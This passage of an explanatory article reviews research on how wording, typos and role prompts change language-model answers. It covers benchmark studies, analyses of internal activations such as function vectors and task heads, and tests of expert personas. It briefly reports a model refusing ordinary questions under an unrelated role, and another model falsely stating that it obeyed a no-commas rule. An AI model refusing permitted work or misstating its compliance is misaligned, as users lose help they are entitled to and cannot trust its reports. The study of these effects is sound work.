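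Results for Claude hint at how much unreadable replies matter. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out questions whose answers they couldn't extract. Claude then scored 92.0% on the original questions and 89.2% on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, a loss of 2.8 points. In the main results, it scored 78.6% on the original questions, and the same three changes lowered its score by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. Unreadable replies may explain part of the difference, but so may the averaging, because the separate analysis seems to pool all the questions while the main one gives each benchmark equal weight. Some loss remains even without the unreadable replies, and asking Claude to reason in writing first reduced it only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

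Researchers can also introduce errors when they rewrite the questions. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the scores of 23 models fell by an average of 7.72 points. Rearranging the parts of sentences lowered scores by only 1.64 points. This seems to contradict *Brittlebench*, where changing vocabulary lowered Claude's score by less than a tenth of a point.

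An example in the paper suggests a reason. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his best-known theory. The substitution changed it to "Ladder of necessities", which a psychology student might well not recognize. The rewriting model was told to preserve technical terms, but here it didn't. One example can't show how often that happened, but the 7.72 points must partly reflect questions whose meaning had changed.

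Kostić and colleagues also used a medical benchmark with free-form answers, which a language model scored against clinical guidelines. Synonyms lowered scores much less on this benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 0.3 points out of 50, compared with 8.3 out of 100 on MMLU. This fits the argument of Hua and colleagues, though the two tests differ in more than their scoring.

### Dividing up the variance

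An average loss can't show how often individual answers change. To measure that, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into a part that belongs to the questions and a part that belongs to the wording. Let Y be 1 when the model gets a question right and 0 when it gets it wrong, let D stand for the question and P for the version of the prompt:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

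The first term, the item part, is the variance across questions in the share of wordings under which the model answers correctly. It is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second term, the prompt part, is the variance between wordings of the same question, averaged over the questions. It is zero if rewording a question never changes whether the model answers correctly.

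Take two questions, A and B, in four wordings each. The model gets A right all four times and B right twice.

- The shares are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. Each is 0.25 from the mean, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625.
- The results for A don't vary, so its variance is 0. The variance for B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the two, 0.125, is the prompt part.
- The total is 0.1875. As a check, the model is right six times out of eight, and 0.75 × 0.25 is also 0.1875.

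The prompt part is 0.125 of the total variance of 0.1875, or two thirds. Romanou and colleagues call this fraction the brittleness score. The score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA.

The score is a share of the total variance, so it doesn't measure how large that variance is, and a model that gets nearly everything right can have a high score because of a handful of questions. The score also depends on which changes the researchers include. Heavier typos would raise it even if the model stayed the same.

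Run-to-run variation inflates the prompt part too. Suppose wording makes no difference to question B, and the model has an even chance of getting it right each time. If a researcher runs each of the four wordings once, all four results will agree only one time in eight. The other seven times, the calculation will attribute chance variation to the wording.

Running every wording several times helps separate the effect of wording from chance, because the analysis can then include a third term for the variance between runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they describe the part of the variance they attribute to the prompt as an upper bound. They expect chance to contribute little when decoding is close to deterministic. They ran Claude at temperature zero, but GPT-5 seems to accept only the default temperature, so chance may have contributed more to its results.

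### Steady averages, unsteady answers

If we add a question C, which the model gets right under only the two wordings that made it fail on B, every wording produces two right answers out of three. The accuracy is then 67% each time, and its standard deviation across wordings is zero. But the results for B and C each have a variance of 0.25, which makes the prompt part 0.167 out of a total of 0.222, so three quarters of the variance still comes from wording.

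This is one reason the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues mostly measured whether a model's average score holds steady, while the brittleness score measures whether individual results do. Hua and colleagues' twelve templates were also all legible English, whereas scores in *Brittlebench* fell most when the text was not. When *Brittlebench* used clean paraphrases, most models lost about a point or less, with GPT-5 as the clear exception.

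Hua and colleagues collected evidence on individual questions as well. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, under all twelve templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. This is how often a question got the same verdict, right or wrong, all twelve times:

| Benchmark | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
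|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six together | 73% |

They present these figures as evidence that templates matter little, but at least one template changed the verdict on more than a quarter of the questions, and on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions.

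Requiring twelve identical verdicts is strict, and percentages based on 50 questions are rough. Some verdicts may have flipped by chance, even with greedy decoding. In the mathematics benchmark, each template also came with its own solved examples, so wording wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, the figures for the harder tests suggest that wording sensitivity is not mainly an artefact.

A rough calculation shows that these flips are compatible with Gemma-2's small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge. The test has about 1,170 questions, so if 14% of them are unstable, that makes about 164. Real answers won't behave so neatly, but suppose the model effectively tosses a coin for each of these whenever the template changes, and never changes its answer to the rest. The standard deviation of its score would be √(164 × 0.25) / 1,170, or about 0.55 percentage points, close to the measured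 value of 0.5.

The answer flips caused by rewording largely cancel out over a thousand questions, so they matter less for comparing two models than for a user who asks one question, in one wording, and acts on the answer.

That user won't necessarily notice the problem by repeating the prompt. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes from a lung cancer dataset and asked them to pick the 20 most likely to differ in activity between two kinds of tissue. With the temperature set to zero, the models were almost perfectly consistent across ten runs of each prompt.

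Riasat then compared the lists from two similar prompts using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on either. For two lists of 20, GPT-5.2's score of 0.74 means 17 genes in common, and Gemini's 0.08 means three. Claude scored 1.00, but a high score doesn't show that the lists are good. In every run with another ranking prompt, Claude listed 20 genes that weren't in the table.

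The two prompts differ in more than phrasing, although Riasat calls them semantically equivalent. Under one, the model has to weigh each gene's effect size together with the statistical evidence. Under the other, it has to go mainly by effect size and use the statistical evidence only to break ties. A human analyst who followed both instructions carefully might also produce two different lists, so Gemini's answers could have changed because it followed the instructions, not because it is sensitive to wording.

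## How a change of wording alters the computation inside the model

Benchmarks can show that a rewording changed an answer, but not where in the model the change arose. To find that out, researchers need to read and overwrite the model's activations, so in practice they use open and usually small models. One 2026 study measured how much a model's internal state differs between two wordings. Another from the same year looked for attention heads that carry information about which task the prompt sets, and tested whether some wordings activate them more strongly than others.

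### A limit on how much a probability can change

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) split the model in two at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point turn the prompt into a hidden state, the residual-stream vector at the last token position. The later layers turn this hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

Call the hidden state h₀ for the original prompt and h₁ for a paraphrase, and let Δh be the difference, h₁ − h₀. The gradient, g, lists how fast the log probability of some token y rises or falls as each entry of h₀ changes. Multiplying each entry of Δh by its rate and adding up the results gives an estimate of the total change:

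log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line near h₀. The dot product on the right equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle φ between them. Since a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, the change can't be larger than the product of the lengths, a result known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

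|g · Δh| = ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ |cos φ| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖

For example, suppose hidden states had only two entries and g were (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. A paraphrase that moves the state by (3, 4), a distance of 5, raises the log probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. This is the most the bound allows, 0.5 × 5, and it makes the token about twelve times as likely. A paraphrase that moves the state by (4, −3) covers the same distance but changes the log probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

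Liu and Chu measured both lengths in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all with about four billion parameters or fewer. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) into twelve prompt templates, and took y to be the letter of the correct answer. They also used Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions.

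In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two paraphrases grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose too, as it did in every model tested. In ResNet, an image classifier trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network, then spread out again in the final stage. The paper concludes that language models disperse inputs with the same meaning where an image classifier would cluster them, and that this allows the probabilities to differ.

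### Distance and difference

A large bound allows a large change in the log probability but doesn't guarantee one, as the (4, −3) paraphrase shows. In a real model, the change can be far smaller than the bound. A hidden state in Llama3.2-3B has 3,072 entries, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If Δh pointed in a random direction, the cosine would typically be about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, and the log probability would change by about 2% of the bound. Real paraphrases don't change the hidden state at random, but they can still have almost no effect when the bound is large.

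Some of the growth in distance is also unavoidable in any model that uses its prompt. When two templates both end in "Answer:", the vector at the last position starts from the same token in both, so it can't reflect the difference in wording until attention heads bring in information from earlier positions.

Hidden states also get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth across models. If two vectors of length 10 are 1 apart and both grow to length 700 with the angle between them unchanged, they end up 70 apart. This increase in distance would hardly affect the model's computation, because each layer normalises its input before using it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the computation therefore depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its size. Liu and Chu scaled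 the ResNet vectors to length 1, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart, and their distances are not comparable with a distance of 70 between unscaled hidden states.

This objection applies less to the bound than to the distance. When hidden states get longer, the distance between them grows, but a step of a given size turns them through a smaller angle, so the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion. The bound is the product of the two and stays about the same. In some layers of the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance suddenly fell and the gradient suddenly jumped, which is what a change of scale would produce. The rise in the bound is therefore better evidence of dispersal than the figure of 70.

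The derivation's straight-line estimate, however, is reliable only if the two hidden states are close together. Liu and Chu justify the estimate by arguing that paraphrases are close in meaning, but they then find that the states move far apart. They acknowledge that the estimate may introduce errors, and if it does, the true change could exceed the bound.

A steady shift in a model's hidden state can change its output either steadily or abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. They replaced the hidden state after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' states, and shifted the mixture from one to the other in small steps. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely changed at first,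 jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. With two sentences about "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. A hidden state can move some distance within one with little effect on the output, but a short step across a boundary can change the output a lot, so distance alone is a poor predictor of what the model will do. The steady change between similar sentences supports Liu and Chu's approximation, but that result came from a model with half a billion parameters. In larger models of the same family, similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike.

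*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) offers evidence against simple dispersal in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers fitted a transformation that turned the model's activations under one question into its activations under a paraphrase of a second question, then tested it on activations from the second question's original wording. The transformation largely carried over, and worked better in the later layers, where Liu and Chu found paraphrases furthest apart. Both results could be right if paraphrases drift apart in ways that matter little to the answer but share the change that does matter.

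Liu and Chu also ran a steering experiment. They started the model on one wording, overwrote its hidden state at some layer with the hidden state from a second wording, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the correct answer's log probability with that from an ordinary run on the second wording. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, with each difference also converted into a ratio of probabilities:

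| Where they overwrote the hidden state | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

When researchers replaced the hidden state at the last position of one wording with the state from the other, the difference between the outputs shrank in all eleven models, and it shrank more when they intervened at later layers. They take this as confirmation that the distance between the states causes wording sensitivity, but their method partly guarantees the result. Replacing the state after the last layer would have made the two outputs match exactly, because the model computes the probabilities from that vector alone. The replacement also changes both the vector's direction and its distance from the other vector, so the experiment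 can't separate their effects. It does show that the hidden state at the last position carries much of the effect of the wording. The rest presumably arrives in later layers, through attention heads that still read from the first wording's tokens.

Part of the measured sensitivity may have little to do with the question. Four of the twelve templates end in "Answer:", while several others end right after the last option, so the model may start a new line before giving a letter. The letter's probability as the next token may then be a poor guide to the model's answer, as with the "I have chosen option" template. This would help explain why, in nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the answer token's score than the question did.

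The measurements are more useful for comparing kinds of edit. In most cases typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Typos also reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more than paraphrases did in *Brittlebench*. One group of edits happened to change a role, turning "a very helpful AI assistant" into a "useful", "smart" or "friendly" one. In Qwen1.5-4B these edits moved the state further than edits near the end of the prompt, such as replacing "correct answer" with "suitable answer", but in the two smaller Qwen models the edits near the end moved it further.

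### Function vectors

The distance between two hidden states does not show what differs between them. Another line of research started with that content, looking for where a model represents the task it has been given.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts of solved examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and put the recorded outputs back into the model one head at a time. This technique, activation patching, shows how much each head helps to recover the correct answer. A small number of heads mattered, and the sum of their average outputs is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task on a prompt that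 contains no examples.

Written instructions and examples for the same task, such as naming a capital, can produce function vectors that come mostly from different attention heads, which makes it harder to say what different wordings share. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions as well as from examples. The vectors from instructions also worked, raising accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

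Function vectors also reflect the prompt's format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same concept from open questions and from multiple-choice questions, and found them nearly at right angles. In one test they asked Llama-3.1-70B about the word "salty" and added a vector for "give the opposite". A vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples raised the probability of the first syllables of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice examples mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

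Opiełka and colleagues found heads that represent the concept similarly across prompt formats. Almost none of them were among the heads that make up function vectors. Adding their output steered the model more consistently than adding function vectors, but less strongly. A model can therefore represent what two prompts have in common and still produce its answer largely through components that respond differently to each.

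### Heads whose output describes the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found another kind of task representation, which instructions and examples share to a much greater extent. When they used different prompts to ask Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of the same words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four.

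The logit lens ranks the tokens that a head's output favours by comparing that output with the model's learned vector for every token, just as the model does with its final hidden state. With this lens, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favours "cities" and its Chinese equivalent for both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". For a prompt about which company produces the Mini E, the same head favours "companies".

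Yang, Li and colleagues call such components lexical task heads. For each task they listed descriptive words, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its ten top-ranked tokens is on the list, and it qualifies for a style of prompt if it does so on at least 10% of the prompts. That threshold is far above chance, because ten tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would match a list of twenty words only about once in 640 prompts. A head could also qualify by copying "city" from an instruction that contains the word. The example prompts guard against this because they give only the names of countries and their capitals.

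The study covers 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and 17 simple tasks. In most of the tasks, the model has to recall a single fact, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument, or change a word, such as putting a verb into the past tense. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which provided the main results, instructions and examples shared on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads. Davidson and colleagues found only a small overlap, but they selected heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang, Li and colleagues selected them by the words their output favours. The two methods pick out largely different heads, so the findings don't contradict each other.

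To test whether the shared heads affect the answer, Yang, Li and colleagues also used activation patching. They averaged the heads' outputs over many successful prompts, which removes any particular answer and leaves the general task. Then they scaled up this average and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". The model began to name capitals, and it made little difference whether the average came from instructions or examples. As a control, they inserted outputs from prompts about currencies, which share some of the same heads, but this did not have the same effect.

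The share of performance recovered ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the task, so these heads account for most of what a bare prompt lacks on some tasks but only a small part on others. In two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, the share was between 12% and 50%.

### The Bluesmobile

One of the 17 tasks is to name a product's maker. For the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the expected answer is "Dodge", but the model sometimes answers with the name of the film. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that "Bluesmobile" triggers several associations, including the film and the manufacturer, and that the task heads normally steer the model towards the manufacturer. If the prompt activates those heads only weakly, the model names the film because that association is stronger.

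The associations come from other components called retrieval heads, whose output favours possible answers such as "Tokyo" over descriptions such as "city". When the researchers amplified the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads favoured the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. This fits a two-step process in which the lexical task heads specify the kind of answer and the retrieval heads supply it.

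A prompt can also activate the wrong task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second pair is ambiguous, because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. The model answered "America". Ambiguous prompts activated the heads for companies less, and the heads for countries more, than prompts with clear examples such as "Gmail: Google".

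"America" may not be a failure, since a person might read the list the same way. This doubt is stronger in a second test, where the model had to choose a number from a pair. With the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, which imply choosing the even number, the model was right 94% of the time. Changing the second example to [4, 3] → 4 made "choose the first number" an equally good rule, and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had presumably adopted that rule, which fit the examples but which the researchers scored as wrong. The words for the heads don't fit perfectly here either. The heads that the study links to choosing the even number favoured "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe the list better than the rule.

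The evidence that weak activation causes ordinary failures is partly correlational. Successful prompts activated more lexical task heads than failed prompts did, and the heads' output vectors were longer. In 14 of the 17 tasks, either the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose along with accuracy as the researchers added solved examples to a prompt. But extra examples change much else in the model, so this can't show that the heads caused the improvement.

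To test causation, Yang, Li and colleagues took prompts that had failed and replaced the heads' outputs with an amplified average from successful prompts. This repaired some of the failures. But it doesn't prove that the prompts originally failed because the signal was weak, since strong enough amplification can override a task that the prompt made clear. In their programming experiment, for example, when they moderately amplified the "Python" heads, the model wrote Python 90% of the time in response to prompts that called for JavaScript. With more amplification, it just repeated the word "Python".

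### Why some wordings produce a weak signal

Lexical task heads offer an explanation, which the Taylor bound does not, of how a model can have the ability to do a task but use it under only some wordings. The task heads are available in each case, but some prompts activate them too weakly to overcome a competing association. Yang, Li and colleagues don't show why a particular phrase makes the signal weak, so nobody could use their results to predict which of two new instructions will work better without running the model on both.

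Even with the intermediate steps in view, the cause can be hard to find. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) follows five wordings of a counting instruction through Llama-3.2-3B. The correct answer was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and the remaining two, which the paper labels "how many" and "tally", produced 10. The researchers used the logit lens to read the leading number just before layer 26, near the end of the model:

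| Wording | Leading number before layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |

Under the original wording, the correct number was ahead late in the computation, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Under the "tally" wording, the model answered correctly even though the wrong number was ahead at that stage. The researchers looked for a difference in layer 26's contribution, but it had the same sign for the original and "how many" wordings. They reported separate values for each paraphrase and did not propose a single mechanism.

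The logit lens may also miss some task representations, because it can find one only if it resembles a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model towards a task even where the logit lens fails to decode it. Averaging a vector over many prompts also hides what was peculiar to each one. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) therefore extracts a separate function vector from each prompt, which is closer to what studying wording requires.

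Most of the tasks in these experiments have answers of a word or two, and a short list of terms can describe them. The programming test had longer outputs but measured which language the model used rather than whether a rewording made the code better or worse. A request to summarise a contract or plan a research project has no obvious descriptive term like "city" or "opposite", and Yang, Li and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism applies to more abstract tasks.

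They did not test roles either. One of their six instructions for forming plurals begins "You are an English expert", but they did not compare it with the same instruction without the role. Their method would also need to be adapted somewhat, because a role doesn't have to specify a task. A model that has read "You are a cardiologist" may explain a test result, write to a patient or decline to give a diagnosis, so it isn't clear which words should go on the list.

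## What role prompts change in measured behaviour

Early users of chat models expected expert roles to make answers more accurate. "When LLMs first came out people assumed personas would really help," Lennart Meincke, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal. Official guides encouraged this assumption, with Google advising developers to assign a role and OpenAI suggesting "You are a world-class Python developer". The reasoning was that expert-sounding language tends to accompany correct answers, so using it in a prompt should make correct answers more likely.

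The research behind this advice was thin. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve task performance, including one that cast the model as a coin to help it with a coin-flipping task. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without saying which one, and some never ran the same task without a role.

### Expert roles and factual accuracy

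*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) included the no-role comparison that some of those papers lacked. Its 2024 revision tested nine open models on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, both without a role and with each of 162 roles, such as lawyer, ecologist and mother. No role improved accuracy significantly across the models, and a few reduced it on particular models. Accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's field than with roles from other fields, a difference of about ten questions in 2,410.

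Assigning a role changes a model's behaviour more than paraphrasing the prompt does, though it seldom makes answers more accurate. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 roles and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The models' behaviour varied more across the roles than across the paraphrases on all five datasets, which covered beliefs and values as well as facts.

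*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from Wharton, is the most thorough test of expert roles on hard factual questions. It tested six models, all now several generations old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1.0, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

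Eight of the roles were "world-class" experts, one each in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics and history. The other three were a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. All five expert roles they tested with Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro helped somewhat, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

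Matching the expert role to the question's subject didn't help either. Basil and colleagues tested models on physics questions in the roles of physics, mathematics and economics experts, and did the same for other subjects. On GPQA Diamond, none of these pairings beat the baseline. Under an unrelated role, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

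Roles that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy. All three of these roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler role lowered accuracy for four of the six models. But the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points (p = 0.005), the only significant gain on that test. Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model. It may also be chance, since 50 comparisons with no real effect would produce a p-value that low at least once about 22% of the time.

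The baseline already included something of a role. Basil and colleagues used GPQA's default system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." Their results therefore measure how much an expert role adds when the prompt already describes the model as very intelligent. The comparison is realistic because most commercial products also start with a similar line, but it could hide a benefit that any competent-sounding role provides.

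Role prompts may add little to models that reason before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The models were tested with no system prompt, with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and with a prompt that assigned the role of an instructor with a perfect score and set out a method for eliminating wrong answers. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions. GPT-5 scored 98.8% without a system prompt, so the instructor prompt could have corrected about a dozen answers at most. The two smallest models had far more room to improve, at 57% and 63%, but their scores changed by less than two percentage points, one up and one down.

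### What a role ought to do

Most studies measure how a role affects accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues first defined three requirements for what a role should do. M(p) is a model's accuracy on a task under role p, and M(∅) is its accuracy with no role.

- Expertise advantage is M(expert) − M(∅), which should not be negative. A good model should do its best without being told to, so an expert role need not help, but it should not hurt.
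- Robustness is the lowest value of M(p) − M(∅) among roles that have nothing to do with the task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" for a mathematics problem. It should be zero.
- Fidelity is the agreement between the order in which a set of roles should perform and the order in which they do. It should be positive.

They measured fidelity with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a geometry expert should beat an algebra expert on geometry problems, and both should beat a historian. If the algebra expert comes first, followed by the geometry expert and then the historian, two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

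These requirements change how to interpret some of the Wharton results. A model that plays a toddler and fails graduate physics questions loses accuracy but satisfies the fidelity requirement. Gemini's refusals under the wrong expert role are also faithful in a sense, since an economist might well decline a question about organic chemistry. The highest accuracy and a convincing toddler are therefore incompatible goals.

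Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role.

Simple roles such as "an expert in biology" brought no significant gain on average, in line with Zheng and Basil, but narrower roles written for each question did bring one. A Gemma model wrote these by reading the question and proposing a speciality, such as Minoan civilization or the properties of the ceiling function. Such a role also gives the answering model a hint about the question's topic, and for the smallest models, that hint comes from a more capable model. The gain may be due as much to the hint as to the role.

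Robustness was much worse. The irrelevant details were twelve names and six favourite colours, and at least one of them significantly reduced accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The largest drops were almost 30 points. Larger models did no better. The 59% figure came from both Llama-3.1-70B, when told a favourite colour, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, when told a name.

The robustness measure is strict, because it takes the worst result in each group. If every name shifted a model's score at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of twelve would on average fall 1.6 points below the baseline. But a separate analysis of all the names and colours together also found a significant average loss, and random shifts this small can't produce a drop of 30 points. Part of that drop might come from unrecognised answers, since a program extracted the answers by matching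 patterns in the text.

Performance only sometimes matched the expertise of the assigned role. The largest Llama and Gemma models usually did worse when the role had less education, while most of the smaller models showed no clear trend across education levels. Across all models, scores rose by 0.7 points with each step up in education, 0.8 points with each step up in specialisation, and only 0.2 points with each step towards the relevant field.

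Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes, and having the model answer without a role and then revise its answer in the role. Both approaches made the models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust but harmed the smaller ones. Revision also tended to reduce fidelity, presumably because the models stayed close to their first answers.

### Deeper answers that break the rules

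People usually assign a role when they want open-ended help, such as feedback "like a professor" or a plan from a senior engineer, and rarely to get a multiple-choice question right. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests of this kind from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They wrote each request in two versions that differed only in whether they assigned a role, and discarded tasks that made no sense without one.

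They gave both versions the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Another model then played the user for the rest of a conversation of three to five turns. To score qualities that a program can't check, a judge model answered yes-or-no questions written from the version without the role. The share of questions passed became a score from 1 to 5.

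The table gives two of the measures for all eight models. Expert depth covers things like awareness of trade-offs and unusual cases, and the last two columns show how often a response obeyed all its rules:

| Model | Expert depth, no role | Expert depth, role | All rules obeyed, no role | All rules obeyed, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 | 3.55 | 77% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 3.76 | 80% | 53% |
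| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | 3.91 | 80% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 85% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 75% | 58% |

Six of the eight models gave clearly deeper answers with a role. Llama's gain of 0.05 was not statistically significant. All eight broke the rules more often with a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

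One task was to write a framework and Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic prediction pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added, the answer used methods suited to rare events and included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally used against sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The prompt also limited the answer to exactly eight sentences, which leaves little room for such detail.

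In another case, the user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German. The response was not to contain any commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern, so it passed. As an "analyst", it also introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a note on usage, and it failed because this extra text contained four commas. The model had applied the ban to the pattern but not to its explanation, and wrote in the note, "This regex does not include commas as per your instruction."

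An analyst would normally explain such a pattern. On one account, a role prompt selects a character along with its habits, so a model playing an analyst would add an explanation and break the rule. A program that inserts the reply straight into other code needs the bare pattern, while a person might prefer the answer with the explanation. The comma check also does not test whether the pattern works. The bare pattern would miss "Monatsgehalt", the ordinary German word for a month's salary, because it requires a hyphen in the middle.

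The extra text doesn't seem to be the main cause of the broken rules in general. The odds of satisfying a given rule were about an eighth as high with a role as without, and that ratio hardly changed when Ji and colleagues adjusted for the length of the first response. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of the whole text, such as required words and length limits, and less for rules about its outer form, such as a title.

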